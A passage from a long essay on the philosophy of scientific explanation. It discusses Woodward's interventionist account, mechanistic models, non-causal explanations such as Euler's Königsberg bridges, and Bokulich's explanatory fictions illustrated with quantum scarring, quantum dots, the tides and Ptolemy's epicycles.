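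Above this threshold, explanations can be deeper or shallower, and Hitchcock and Woodward describe seven ways one generalization can be more invariant than another. For example, it may be more accurate over the same range of interventions, or it may hold over a wider range, as special relativity does at speeds where Newton's laws fail. If two ranges overlap only partly, the better generalization may be the one that covers both increases and decreases from the actual value.

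Gaps in the range are a defect. Galileo's law of free fall, with rounded numbers, is *h* = 5*t*², where *h* is the height of the drop in metres and *t* is the time in seconds. Hitchcock and Woodward consider doctored versions such as

*h* + (*h* − 5)(*h* − 20) = 5*t*².

Galileo's law and the doctored law both give 1 second for a drop of 5 metres and 2 seconds for 20 metres. For 10 metres, Galileo's law gives about 1.4 seconds, while the doctored law gives *t*² = −8, which no real time can satisfy. The doctored law still holds under an intervention that moves the ball from 5 metres to 20, but Hitchcock and Woodward don't count it as explanatory at all. They suggest requiring a generalization to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values.

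One generalization can also be less sensitive than another to how a change comes about. The plant equation goes wrong if all the season's water arrives on the last day, and an equation with a separate variable for each week's water would do better. A generalization can also be less sensitive to background conditions. Hitchcock and Woodward think this is always a matter of including a variable that the other generalization leaves out, and they regard it as perhaps the most fundamental way to gain depth. For example, a 20-metre fall takes about 2 seconds on Earth and about 3.3 on Mars. Galileo's law with its terrestrial constant gives 2 seconds everywhere, but Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they give both times.

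Depth in this sense is different from breadth. Joining Galileo's law to the gas law of Boyle and Charles with "and" produces a generalization that applies to more systems than Galileo's law alone, but it adds nothing about what the time of a fall depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward make the same point about two neural circuits, one found in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail. If the generalizations describing the two circuits hold under the same interventions, the explanation of the common circuit is no deeper than that of the rare one. They also accept that depth can conflict with accuracy, because an equation fitted to plant data may predict height better than a deeper physiological theory.

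It is less clear which variables an explanation should use. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that Woodward's account does not constrain variables enough to rank explanations properly. Psychological and economic variables meet the condition for causal relevance as easily as physical ones. But if the best explanation is the one that answers the most w-questions, it would seem always to be the most detailed physical description. Imbert (2013) similarly worries that making an explanation deeper in Woodward's sense may mean adding facts that help control a system but are irrelevant to explaining the fact in question.

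Woodward later answered the first objection by arguing that coarse variables can *screen off* fine ones. For example, once the temperature and pressure of a gas are fixed, the exact motions of its molecules make almost no further difference to its other thermodynamic properties. This justifies leaving the molecules out of some explanations, but someone must first choose what to explain, and the molecules do matter for explaining other things. Structural fit had a similar gap, since someone had to name the relations before checking the match. The intervention test is still an advance, because once the variables are chosen, a wrong model such as the barometer equation fails it.

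### Models that map onto mechanisms

Many explanations in biology and neuroscience describe a mechanism, a set of parts that interact in an organized way to produce some behaviour. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver turned this into a requirement on models, known as the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. In Kaplan's 2011 version, which Bokulich discusses, a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to identifiable components, activities and organizational features of the mechanism responsible, and that the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the components.

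An aneroid barometer can serve as an example. Rising air pressure squeezes a sealed metal capsule, the capsule moves a lever, and the lever moves the needle. Compare two models of the instrument:

- pressure → capsule → lever → needle
- pressure → lever → capsule → needle

With suitable equations, both models give the correct reading at every pressure, and every variable in both refers to a real part. But if someone jams the lever, the needle stops while the capsule keeps responding to the pressure. The correct model implies this, whereas the model that puts the lever before the capsule implies that the capsule will stop responding too, so it fails the mapping requirement.

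The requirement therefore combines structural fit with intervention. The model's variables must map onto parts, and interventions specify the relation that the mapping must preserve. This answers Newman's objection for such models, because an arbitrary list of pairs can't stand in for the relation *causes* when jamming the lever either stops the capsule or doesn't. The requirement also provides a direction, which isomorphism alone lacked.

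Craver uses interventions to decide what belongs to a mechanism. Roughly, a part belongs if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and if making the whole behave that way changes the part. By this test, the lever is part of the mechanism but the maker's name on the dial is not.

But the mapping requirement is stricter than Woodward's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a randomized trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how it works. Woodward could accept the drug as a shallow explanation, whereas a strict mechanist would say that a bare link between input and output describes no mechanism. Kaplan also finds it highly plausible that more accurate and detailed models explain better. Bokulich objects that this standard excludes fictional, metaphorical and strongly idealized models, and critics have similarly criticized Craver's low rating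 of the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

The claim about detail is the weaker part of the mechanists' case. Smoking makes a difference to most cases of lung cancer, while any single carcinogen in the smoke makes a difference only to some. Someone who wants to know why lung cancer is common among smokers would learn more from the general fact about smoking than from a precise account of one carcinogen. Craver and Kaplan have since tried to say when a mechanistic explanation has enough detail. Satisfying the mapping requirement may well be enough to make a model explanatory, but it's doubtful that every explanatory model has to satisfy it.

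### The bridges of Königsberg

Woodward (2000) applied the account only to causal explanation and left open whether there are other kinds. The usual candidate for a non-causal explanation is Leonhard Euler's treatment of the bridges of Königsberg. In the eighteenth century the town had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and the question was whether a person could cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk.

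Euler proved in 1736 that no walk through Königsberg could cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Each time the walker passes through an area, they use two bridges, one to enter and one to leave. Any area that is neither the start nor the end of the walk must therefore have an even number of bridges. A walk has only one start and one end, so at most two areas can have an odd number. All four areas of Königsberg had an odd number (5, 3, 3 and 3), so no such walk existed.

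The explanation involves no forces, materials or laws of nature, but it does answer w-questions. Demolishing any one of the seven bridges would have made the walk possible, because two areas would each have had one bridge fewer, leaving only two areas with an odd number of bridges. Adding a bridge between any two areas would have had the same effect.

Some philosophers deny that the explanation works by showing what the walk depends on, and stress its independence from physical detail. Jansson and Saatsi (2016), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, argue against this with another example. A mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three. Suppose we knew only that her failure was mathematically necessary, and not which numbers would have worked. We would know that physical details didn't matter, but it's not clear we would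 have an explanation. Learning that 24 would have worked helps a little, and learning the general rule helps much more. The independence from physical detail is the same throughout, so it can't account for the improvement.

Strevens treats even these explanations as causal, because he thinks the mathematics represents facts about causal structure that limit what any walker could do. This is plausible for bridges, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it's harder to see how the indivisibility of 23 by three results from a structure's influence on a causal process.

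Saatsi and Pexton (2013), in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, discuss Kleiber's law, which relates an organism's resting metabolic rate *B* to its mass *M* by *B* ∝ *M*^(3/4). An animal 16 times as heavy as another therefore uses energy 8 times as fast. Saatsi and Pexton consider an explanation of the law, which they don't claim is settled. It assumes that the networks that distribute resources, such as blood vessels, serve the whole body, end in units of fixed size, and waste as little energy as possible. From these assumptions, biologists derived a branching, fractal-like geometry and an exponent of *d*/(*d* + 1) for organisms with *d* dimensions. The exponent is 3/4 for three dimensions and would be 2/3 for effectively flat organisms. That answers a w-question, but it is hard to make sense of an intervention on the number of dimensions that all these organisms have.

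### Keeping the direction without the interventions

An obvious response is to keep the w-questions and drop the interventions. Alexander Reutlinger's Counterfactual Theory of Explanation does this for explanations of every kind. It requires that the explanans be at least approximately true, that it imply the explanandum or make it probable, and that the explanandum would have been different if the explanans had been. Causal explanations are the special case in which the explanandum depends causally on the explanans.

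This brings back the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. If the walk through Königsberg had been possible, the bridges would have been different, but the impossibility of the walk doesn't explain why the bridges are where they are. Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, raises this problem for Reutlinger and proposes that the theoretical context sets the direction of explanation, through what the laws of a global theory allow. That may help in physics, but it is less obvious how it would help with bridges, because Euler's theorem holds whatever the laws of physics are.

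Saatsi and Pexton think it is a mistake to require that explanations of regularities show what interventions would change, but they accept that explaining the length of a particular pendulum requires causes. The period of a pendulum is *T* = 2π√(*l*/*g*), where *l* is its length and *g* is the strength of gravity. With *g* unchanged, a pendulum with twice the period would have to be four times as long, but its period doesn't explain its length. The gas law is their example of explaining a regularity. Among containers that hold a fixed amount of gas at 10 degrees Celsius, volume is inversely proportional to pressure, and the ideal gas law seems to explain why. If some of the containers are rigid, changing the pressure won't change their volume, so a strict interventionist would have to say that the law doesn't explain the regularity. Saatsi and Pexton reasonably find this counterintuitive.

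They admit that they haven't explained why regularities and particular facts should differ in this way. Their division doesn't help with Königsberg either. The town's lack of such a walk in 1736 is a particular fact, so by their rule its explanation would have to be causal.

Jansson and Saatsi propose a more specific way to get the direction of explanation right without mentioning causes. The actual layout of the bridges determines whether the walk is possible, but the impossibility of the walk doesn't determine the layout, because many other layouts would also rule it out. Similarly, having 23 strawberries guarantees that the mother fails, but she would also fail with other numbers of strawberries.

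It works because many layouts correspond to one outcome, but whether they do depends on how we describe the layout. Suppose we say only that more than two areas have an odd number of bridges, which is all that Euler's proof needs. As long as the bridges connect all the areas, this is true exactly when the walk is impossible. Each fact then determines the other, so the asymmetry disappears. Jäntgen defends a counterfactual theory with a weakened, non-causal notion of intervention, and accepts that mathematical explanations with this one-to-one form are symmetric. *Is Euler's Explanation of the Non-traversability of Königsberg's Bridges Symmetric or Asymmetric* (Makovník 2022) compares the reconstructions by Reutlinger, Lange and Woodward and concludes that Euler's explanation can only be asymmetric. That fits ordinary judgement better, since hardly anyone would say that the numbers of bridges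 are odd *because* nobody can take the walk.

In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, Woodward (2018) also explores three ways to loosen his original account. One keeps the w-questions (what if things had been different?) but lets some answers concern changes that no intervention could bring about. Another allows generalizations that hold for mathematical or conceptual reasons. A third drops the w-question requirement so that information about what is irrelevant can count as explanatory.

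The Königsberg explanation needs only mathematical generalizations, because people can build and demolish bridges. Changing the layout can change whether the walk is possible, and nobody can make the walk possible without changing the layout. Interventions therefore still show that the layout explains whether the walk is possible, rather than the reverse. They don't clearly show that the odd numbers of bridges explain why the walk is impossible, rather than the reverse, because no change to the bridges could alter one of these facts without altering the other.

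Woodward adds a principle against double explanation. The decisions of the people who built the bridges already explain the layout causally, so we shouldn't also explain it by the impossibility of the walk. Jäntgen replies that this principle helps us decide when to *infer* that one thing explains another, but doesn't account for what makes the direction correct. Elliott and Lange made much the same complaint about flagpoles. Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, goes further and argues that Woodward, Saatsi and Pexton, and Jansson and Saatsi all fail. Each has to add something to counterfactual dependence to get a direction, and Lange doubts that what they add fits non-causal explanations.

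Lange's verdict is probably right about any single rule, though the rules do better in combination. Jansson and Saatsi's idea doesn't work for the flagpole, because the shadow's length and the sun's angle together determine the height, but interventions do give the direction of explanation there. In a space of *d* dimensions, gravity would presumably weaken with distance *r* as 1/*r*^(*d* − 1), and circular orbits are stable only if the force weakens more slowly than 1/*r*³. Stable planetary orbits are therefore possible in three dimensions but not in four or more. Nobody can intervene on the number of dimensions, but Jansson and Saatsi's idea still gives a direction, because having three dimensions determines whether stable orbits are possible, while their possibility doesn't determine the number of dimensions, since they would also be possible in two. Samuel Schindler objects that Bokulich's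 account, which also does without interventions, has no way to exclude reversed explanations.

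## How can a model with false parts explain by its structure?

Physicists sometimes explain the behaviour of electrons with a model in which each electron moves along a definite path, like a billiard ball. According to quantum mechanics, electrons have no such paths, and the physicists who use the model know this. The paths are therefore fictions, not just idealizations.

Hans Vaihinger, who wrote the classic philosophical work on scientific fictions, thought fictions could be useful in science but give only an illusion of understanding. In *Explanatory Fictions*, Bokulich (2009) argues that some fictions genuinely explain, and offers an account of explanation to show how.

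### Three conditions

Bokulich sets three conditions for a model explanation:

- The explanation makes essential reference to a scientific model, which idealizes or fictionalizes its target.
- The model correctly captures the pattern of counterfactual dependence in the target, so people can use it to answer a wide range of w-questions.
- A justificatory step specifies where the model applies, and how far people can trust it there.

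The second condition is structural. Bokulich requires the model's counterfactual structure to be isomorphic, in the relevant respects, to that of the phenomenon, though she uses "isomorphic" loosely. The model must capture how the outcome depends on other things. A part of the model can therefore have no counterpart in the target, as long as the model correctly implies how the outcome would change if those things changed. This condition demands less than the mechanists' mapping requirement. Critics think it demands too little, because Ptolemy's epicycles seem to meet it too.

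Bokulich takes the w-questions from Woodward but not his interventions, so her account isn't limited to causal explanation. She counts causal explanation as one of four kinds, which differ in why the outcome depends on what the model uses to explain it.

| Kind of explanation | Why the dependence holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What the model represents produces the outcome | Low pressure brings a storm |
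| Mechanistic | What the model represents are the parts of the system | A capsule and a lever move a barometer's needle |
| Law-based | The outcome follows from laws that the model cites | Mercury rises in a heated thermometer |
| Structural | The mathematical structure of a theory limits which states or behaviours are possible | An electron between two walls can have only certain energies |

The last example is simpler than any of Bokulich's own. Quantum mechanics describes an electron by a wavefunction, a wave whose squared size at each point gives the probability of finding the electron there. Between two impenetrable walls the wave has to vanish at both ends, so a whole number *n* of half-wavelengths must fit into the gap, as on a guitar string. If the electron has mass *m* and the walls are a distance *L* apart, the possible energies are

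*E* = *n*²*h*² / (8*mL*²),

where *h* is Planck's constant. This answers w-questions. If the gap were twice as wide, for instance, each energy would be a quarter as large. But nothing pushes the electron into these states. The theory simply doesn't allow any others.

The line between structural and law-based explanation isn't very sharp here, since the energies also follow from a law, the Schrödinger equation. The case for treating structural explanation as a separate category is stronger when the model contains fictions, because orbits that don't exist can't cause anything or be parts of a mechanism, and the classical laws that describe them don't hold for electrons.

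### Scars in a stadium

Bokulich's main examples come from semiclassical mechanics, which uses classical paths to approximate quantum behaviour. One example is a billiard table shaped like a stadium, with two straight sides joined by semicircles. A ball bouncing around it without friction almost always ends up covering the whole table evenly, but a few launches send the ball round the same closed path for ever. King's *On Structural Accounts of Model-Explanations* lists a rectangle, a V and a bow tie among the shapes of these periodic orbits. Many of these orbits are unstable, so a ball that starts slightly off the path soon leaves it.

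An electron in a stadium has states of definite energy, each with its own wave pattern, but no path. Before the 1980s physicists widely assumed that these patterns would look random. In 1984 Eric Heller showed that some of the states must have extra probability along the unstable orbits that a classical ball could follow. Physicists call these concentrations scars.

*The paradoxical phenomenon of quantum scarring* (Kaplan, Heller and Keski-Rahkonen, 2026) explains scars by following a wavepacket, a short burst of wave, along a periodic orbit. Part of the packet returns to its starting point whenever a classical ball would, after one period *T*, 2*T*, 3*T* and so on. At some energies the returning wave is in step with the original and strengthens it. States near those energies tend to have more probability than average along the orbit, while states at energies in between, where the waves are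 out of step, tend to have less. Because the returns are a time *T* apart, the favoured energies are about *h*/*T* apart.

How strong the scars are depends on how unstable the orbit is. Let *μ* be the orbit's instability exponent, so that a small deviation from the path grows by a factor of *e*^*μ* on each circuit. To measure scarring, physicists work out how much each state overlaps with a packet on the orbit, and then divide the average of the squared overlaps by the square of the average overlap. The result is 1 if every state overlaps equally, and 2 or 3 for random waves. For a well-placed packet, and assuming that the wave's much later returns are random, Kaplan and colleagues give

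ratio = π × (ratio for random waves) / *μ*.

If random waves would give 3, an orbit with *μ* = 1 gives about 9.4, and a more stable one with *μ* = 0.5 gives about 18.8.

We can therefore use the model to answer w-questions about the enclosure. If the stadium were longer, the bow tie would be longer too. The scars would follow the new path, and the energies at which they tend to appear would be closer together. If a change in the walls made the orbit less stable, the scars would fade. But the orbit determines only the average properties of the states in a band of energies. Which of those states have the strongest scars also depends on what the wave does much later, and nobody can calculate that from the orbit alone.

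A physicist can predict scars without using classical orbits, by solving the Schrödinger equation for a wave that vanishes at the walls. Bokulich accepts this but thinks the orbits give an insight into the pattern that the solution alone doesn't. For the justificatory step, she relies on Gutzwiller's periodic orbit theory, a method for approximating the density of quantum states from classical periodic orbits.

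The evidence for scars is now good. Experimenters imaged them in microwave cavities and other classical-wave systems in the 1990s. In 2024 researchers imaged them directly in a quantum system for the first time, using electrons in a stadium-shaped region of graphene. One state had extra probability along a figure-of-eight orbit, and another had less probability than average along its path.

But an orbit-shaped pattern doesn't always have this explanation. If theorists add random bumps to a circular well in a calculation, strong scars can appear along the original well's periodic orbits. These scars form because states with nearly equal energies combine in ways that make the effect of the bumps as large or as small as possible. Someone who knew only that a pattern matched an orbit could therefore explain it wrongly. Kaplan and colleagues consider it an open question whether periodic orbits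 are essential to every type of scar.

### Conductance peaks in a quantum dot

*Distinguishing Explanatory from Nonexplanatory Fictions* (Bokulich 2012) discusses a fiction that physicists agree is explanatory. The fiction concerns a quantum dot, a semiconductor that confines electrons to a very small flat region. Contacts called leads connect the dot weakly to a circuit, so an electron can sometimes tunnel in or out.

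Electrons in the dot repel any others that might enter. But at certain voltages the circuit compensates for this repulsion, and the number of electrons in the dot fluctuates between *N* and *N* + 1. The dot then conducts much better, so a graph of conductance against voltage has a series of peaks. The peaks differ in height, and the model explains the pattern.

Almost every classical path inside an irregular dot is chaotic, but there are infinitely many unstable periodic orbits among them. The orbits that matter most are those that come close to the leads. Three features of such an orbit have consequences for the peaks:

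| Feature of the orbit | What it predicts | What would happen if it were different |
|---|---|---|
| Period | how the heights rise and fall from peak to peak | with a longer period, the heights would complete a cycle over fewer peaks |
| Area | how fast the heights oscillate as the magnetic field changes | with twice the area, they would oscillate twice as fast |
| Lyapunov exponent, a measure of instability | how the heights are distributed | with a more stable orbit, they should vary more |

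The physical explanation resembles the one for scars. Nguyen (2020), in *Do fictions explain?*, quotes the physicists whose work Bokulich relies on. As the magnetic field or the number of electrons changes, the waves around each orbit go in and out of step. When they are in step around an orbit that passes near the leads, the wavefunction is larger there. This strengthens the dot's connection to the leads and raises the conductance.

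Bokulich says that semiclassical mechanics provides a translation key for this model. Physicists can use the key to turn statements about orbits into true conclusions about the shape of the wavefunction. She stresses that it connects the fictional orbits to the structures or causes underlying the peaks, and doesn't merely convert one set of predictions into another.

The only fiction in the model is that electrons travel along the closed paths a ball could follow in the dot. The dot's shape determines which paths these are and how long they are, whether or not anything travels along them.

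### Schindler's objections

Schindler (2013), in *Explanatory fictions*, concludes that Bokulich's account is unworkable as it stands, partly because Bokulich seems to want fictions to explain on their own while also requiring a further theory to justify them. If the orbits count as explanatory only because semiclassical theory connects them to quantum mechanics, then perhaps it is quantum mechanics that explains the peaks.

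Bokulich replies that this objection confuses two meanings of "autonomous", a word she doesn't use for her models. A model can give more physical insight than the full theory even if physicists need the theory to justify the model. That seems right. A cartographer needs a survey to justify a map, but most people would find a route more easily on the map than in the survey's tables of angles and distances.

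The reply leaves open whether the insight comes from the orbits or only from the mathematics. Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson think physicists start from quantum mechanics and prove theorems about approximate solutions, and that these theorems merely happen to contain some of the mathematics of classical mechanics. Bokulich answers that the physical interpretation matters, because explanations should advance understanding and physicists understand the pattern better when they connect the mathematics to classical motion. She may be right about how physicists come to understand the pattern, but it could depend on the lengths and areas of closed paths even if nobody had ever imagined an electron moving along one.

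Schindler's other objection is that an account without interventions can't rule out reversed explanations. For instance, it leaves unclear why the orbit explains the scar and not the other way round, since a different scar would usually indicate a different orbit.

The dependence could also be spurious. The walls of a stadium determine both the orbits a ball could follow and the patterns a wave could form. Orbits and scars could therefore vary together only because both depend on the walls, as a barometer's reading and the wind vary together because both depend on air pressure.

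The comparison isn't exact, though, because the possible orbits, unlike a barometer's needle, can't be changed while the stadium and everything in it stay the same. Woodward's test therefore applies to the shape of the walls, the voltage and the magnetic field, but not to the orbits alone. Changing the walls, voltage or field changes the scars or the peaks, so the direction of explanation is clear as long as the explanation cites only things of this kind.

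Bokulich says that every account of non-causal explanation faces the problem of direction, and that she outlines a solution for her own account in *Distinguishing Explanatory from Nonexplanatory Fictions*. The first point is true, but it doesn't give her account a direction.

### Two questions about the tides

Nguyen argues that these models explain because they are accurate about what the phenomenon being explained depends on, and that the fictions are not part of the explanation. Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, defends explanatory fictions using the tides, a simpler example than quantum dots, while Nguyen uses the same example to limit what such fictions can explain.

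The difference between high and low tide is greatest around new and full moon, when the tides are called spring tides, and smallest around the half moons, when they are called neap tides. In the Newtonian model, the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on its centre. For each kilogram of water, the difference is

*GM*/(*r* − *R*)² − *GM*/*r*² ≈ 2*GMR*/*r*³,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Moon's mass, *r* is its distance and *R* is the Earth's radius. The pull on the far side is weaker than at the centre by about the same amount, so the oceans bulge on both sides.

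The Sun has about 27 million times the Moon's mass but is about 390 times as far away. Since 27 million divided by 390³ is about 0.46, its effect on the tides is a little under half of the Moon's. If the lunar tide has a size of 1, spring tides have a size of 1.46, because the two effects add up, and neap tides have a size of 0.54, because they partly cancel. If the Moon were 10 per cent farther away, its contribution would fall to about 0.75, and the figures would be 1.21 and 0.29. (Real coasts are messier. Bokulich cites a textbook that counts nearly 400 factors.)

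According to general relativity, however, gravity isn't a force. Masses curve spacetime, and the oceans follow the straightest paths available in it. Oceanographers still explain tides by a gravitational force. Bokulich searched the *Journal of Physical Oceanography* and found no article on tides that mentioned general relativity. She thinks an explanation in terms of curved spacetime would be worse for oceanographers' purposes, because the Newtonian picture shows more clearly what the tides depend on and is easier to combine with factors such as the depth of the ocean.

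Nguyen distinguishes two questions that someone might ask about this model:

- Why does the tidal range vary over the month?
- Why does the tidal range depend on the positions and masses of the Sun, the Moon and the Earth?

The answer to the first question is that the range depends on those positions and masses, which change the tides in the way just calculated. The model represents all of this accurately. The model and the calculation depend on the force, but the force isn't part of the answer. Similarly, the heights of the peaks in a quantum dot depend on its shape, the voltage and the magnetic field, which are all real.

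Nguyen doesn't think this makes the models merely phenomenological, because they show how the outcome would change across many situations, draw on established theory, and weren't built by ad hoc fitting to the data.

The second question, why the dependence holds, is harder for Bokulich. The Newtonian answer, that the bodies exert a force on one another, is false. If oceanographers take the force literally, Nguyen argues, the model is wrong about why the dependence holds and so can't explain it. They can instead let the force stand for whatever behaves approximately like it at the relevant speeds and masses, which is the curvature of spacetime. Similarly, a caricaturist might draw a huge nose to show that someone is nosy. On this reading the model may well explain why the dependence holds, but it no longer misrepresents the world, so it isn't a fiction in Bokulich's sense.

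Bokulich's wording fits either question. She says that the semiclassical model shows how the wavefunction would change if the classical orbit had been different. Taken literally, this is a claim about the model, since an electron has no orbit that could have been different. Her translation key makes sense of the statement, but Nguyen points out that it does so by turning claims about orbits into true claims about waves.

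This is convincing for the tides, but the semiclassical cases seem to need something more. Solving the Schrödinger equation by computer for one stadium after another would also show how the scars depend on the walls, yet physicists still want the orbits. One reason is that they can tell from the orbits *which* changes to the walls matter. A dent where the bow-tie orbit never reaches the wall should make little difference to the energies at which bow-tie scars tend to appear, while moving the wall where the orbit bounces should shift them. This is further, accurate information about the dependence, so Nguyen can accept it without conceding that a falsehood explains anything.

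Nguyen also imagines people who know that there is no Newtonian force but haven't discovered general relativity. Their model would still explain why the tides vary over the month. But it would not explain why the tides depend on the positions of the Sun and the Moon, because these people could not interpret the force as standing for curved spacetime. On this view, discovering how two theories are related can let an old model explain more, even though the discovery doesn't change how the tides depend on the Moon.

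## Can a structural test exclude Ptolemy's epicycles?

Ptolemy, an astronomer in second-century Alexandria, modelled the planets' motions with circles that carry smaller circles, called epicycles. The epicycles don't exist, and neither do the electron paths that semiclassical physicists imagine. Bokulich wants her account to count the electron paths as explanatory but not the epicycles. Since both are fictions and both seem to answer w-questions, it isn't obvious how her account can exclude only the epicycles.

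### How an epicycle makes Mars go backward

Seen from the Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars. About every 780 days it slows, moves westward for some ten weeks, and then turns eastward again. Astronomers call the westward drift retrograde motion.

In a simplified version of Ptolemy's model, the Earth stands still. A point moves around it on a large circle, the deferent, and Mars moves around that point in the same direction on a smaller circle, the epicycle. (Ptolemy also put the Earth off centre and let the point's speed vary, which improves the predictions but makes no difference here.) When Mars is on the outside of the epicycle, the two motions add up and it moves quickly eastward. When it is on the inside, the epicycle carries it westward against the deferent's eastward motion, so Mars moves backward if the epicycle's motion is faster.

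Let *R* be the radius of the deferent and *r* the radius of the epicycle. The point takes *T* days to go round the Earth, and Mars takes *t* days to go round the point, as measured against the stars. Mars goes backward if

*r*/*t* > *R*/*T*.

The values that fit Mars are *T* = 687, *t* = 365 and an epicycle about 0.66 times as large as the deferent. If *R* is 1, then *r*/*t* is about 0.0018 and *R*/*T* is about 0.0015, so Mars goes backward. We can also use the model to answer w-questions. If the epicycle were only half as large as the deferent, *r*/*t* would be about 0.0014, and Mars would slow down regularly but never turn back.

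The modern explanation is that the Earth overtakes Mars on an inside track, and a slower car seems to slide backward in the same way when a faster one passes it. If the orbits are circles, the two accounts agree exactly about where Mars appears in the sky. Write **M** for the position of Mars and **E** for the position of the Earth, both measured from the Sun. The position of Mars as seen from the Earth is then

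**M** − **E** = **M** + (−**E**).

The first term goes round a circle in 687 days, like the point on the deferent. The second goes round a circle the size of the Earth's orbit in 365 days, like Mars on its epicycle. The epicycle of Mars is therefore the Earth's orbit, turned through 180 degrees and attributed to Mars.

### Belot and Jansson's objection

In *Alisa Bokulich, Reexamining the Quantum-Classical Relation*, their review of the book that set out Bokulich's account, Jansson and Belot (2010) ask what could stop someone from treating Ptolemy's model as a structural model explanation. They think it would meet every condition. It is a scientific model, and it shows how retrograde motion depends on the sizes and speeds of the circles, much as the semiclassical model shows how scars depend on the lengths and stability of orbits. The justificatory step also looks easy if it only has to specify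 where people can trust the model, because modern astronomers can work out how accurately epicycles give the planets' positions in the sky.

The equation for **M** − **E** makes the objection harder to answer because it is a translation key like the one Bokulich relies on for electrons. It turns statements about the epicycle of Mars into statements about the Earth's orbit.

Bokulich replies that the model fails the justificatory step, because contemporary science doesn't regard epicycles as an adequate representation of the solar system. In *On Structural Accounts of Model-Explanations*, King agrees that it doesn't, but points out that this doesn't help the structural condition, which requires a model to capture what the explanandum depends on. If every model meets that condition, it can't separate models that explain from models that don't. King tries two ways of making the condition exclude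 epicycles on its own.

### Counting answers

One structural test counts the w-questions that a model answers and calls the model explanatory if it answers enough of them. King objects that Ptolemy's circles are continuous, so even this supposedly non-explanatory model gives infinitely many answers. The model gives the position of every planet at any moment from any place on Earth, along with eclipses, solstices and equinoxes.

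Many of these answers don't answer w-questions. A statement of where Mars will be next Tuesday is a prediction, like the mariners' predictions of the tides. King's conclusion still holds, though, because the epicycle could have had infinitely many sizes, and the model gives Mars's apparent motion for each one. The barometer equation also gives infinitely many answers, one for every setting of the needle.

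A larger range of values doesn't contain more answers either. Doubling pairs each number between 0 and 1 with exactly one number between 0 and 2, so the two ranges contain equally many numbers.

King mentions measuring the size of the range instead of counting its members, but doesn't pursue the idea. It would be hard to do without arbitrary choices, such as whether to use years per turn or turns per year. Suppose one model gives correct answers for epicycles that take between one and two years to turn, and another for epicycles that take between two and four. Measured in years, the second range is twice as large as the first. Measured in turns per year, the first range runs from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 0.25 to 0.5, so the second is half as large.

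King also objects that even a perfect measure would need a threshold, and that no principle determines how many answers are enough. Hitchcock and Woodward's threshold avoids this problem because it concerns the kind of change a generalization must survive, not the number of answers. But Bokulich can't simply adopt their threshold, because it relies on interventions.

### Ranking Newton above Ptolemy

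King finds it more promising to compare the *classes* of w-questions that two models answer. Newton's theory answers the w-questions that Ptolemy's model answers, and it also implies how the orbits would change if the Sun or the planets had different masses, or if the planets were at different distances. Newton's class is larger because it contains all of Ptolemy's and more, so the comparison doesn't require counting questions.

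Newton's answers are also more accurate. Suppose the Earth were half as far from the Sun as Mars is. If we represent this in Ptolemy's model by making the epicycle half as large as the deferent, and leave the periods unchanged, Mars never goes backward. In Newton's theory, the size of an orbit determines its period, so the Earth would go round in about 243 days. Then *r*/*t* would be 0.5/243, or about 0.0021, and Mars would still go backward, because a planet closer to the Sun always overtakes one farther out. Ptolemy's model has no such connection between the size of an epicycle and its period.

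Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, ranks three ways of deducing the present arrangement of the planets from an earlier one. The first uses Newton's laws, the second uses Kepler's, and the third uses only the statement that whenever the planets are arranged as they were then, they will later be arranged as they are now. All three give the right result, but Newton's laws apply to the most other situations and the third deduction's statement to hardly any. Weslake uses the example against Hempel and Oppenheim, whose requirements for explanation don't show why the deduction from Newton's laws seems deeper.

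The comparison ranks Newton above Ptolemy, as Bokulich needs. But she also holds that the semiclassical model of scars explains more deeply than a full quantum calculation, because it answers a wider variety of w-questions. King argues that the same comparison ranks the quantum model higher. The quantum model can give information about the shape of the scars whenever the semiclassical model does, and it remains accurate where the semiclassical approximation is poor or fails. It gives no answers about electron paths, but it gives corresponding answers about how wavepackets spread.

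The comparison also doesn't help when two models cover different phenomena. King imagines a score for structural similarity that gives Ptolemy's model of the planets a 4 and the semiclassical model of scars an 8. Even with those scores, we could reasonably ask whether the semiclassical model explains scars. The ranking could favour a less fundamental model in one case, where the more fundamental theory couldn't derive the phenomenon at all and the less fundamental model therefore offered the best available explanation. That doesn't help Bokulich, because she accepts that physicists can derive scars from the Schrödinger equation.

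King's argument against Bokulich's claim of greater depth is strong, but ranking models by depth can't show that the lower-ranked one explains nothing. The comparison with Newton shows at most that Ptolemy's model explains less deeply. By the same measure, Newton's theory of the tides ranks below general relativity, and few people would conclude that it doesn't explain the tides. King says that Woodward could accept the semiclassical models as shallower explanations but that Bokulich can't, because she wants them to be deeper. But Bokulich makes two claims, that the orbits explain and that they explain more deeply than the quantum calculation, and she could give up the second and keep the first. The comparison would then give her no reason to exclude epicycles.

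### What the orbits can answer

King's ranking of the two models of scars assumes that physicists can use the quantum model to answer every question they can answer with the orbits. That depends on whether a question is about the electron or, as Nguyen would put it, only about the model.

| Question | Answer from the orbits | Answer from the quantum model |
|---|---|---|
| How would the scars change if the stadium were longer? | They would follow the longer orbit, and the energies that favour them would be closer together | Solve the equation again for the new walls |
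| Which state in a narrow band of energies has the strongest scar? | The orbit alone doesn't determine this | Calculate each state and compare them |
| What if the electron's orbit were more stable? | The scars would tend to be stronger | None as worded, because the electron has no orbit |
| Which small dents in the wall would hardly affect the bow-tie scars? | Dents where the bow-tie orbit doesn't touch the wall | A separate calculation for each dent |

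The first two rows support King. The question in the third row can be understood as one about the walls, although the row seems to favour the orbits. The stadium's shape determines whether a ball's path inside it would be stable, even if no ball has ever been there. Physicists can therefore find a shape that would make the path more stable and solve the Schrödinger equation for that shape. The quantum model gives the answer, although they need some classical geometry to choose the shape.

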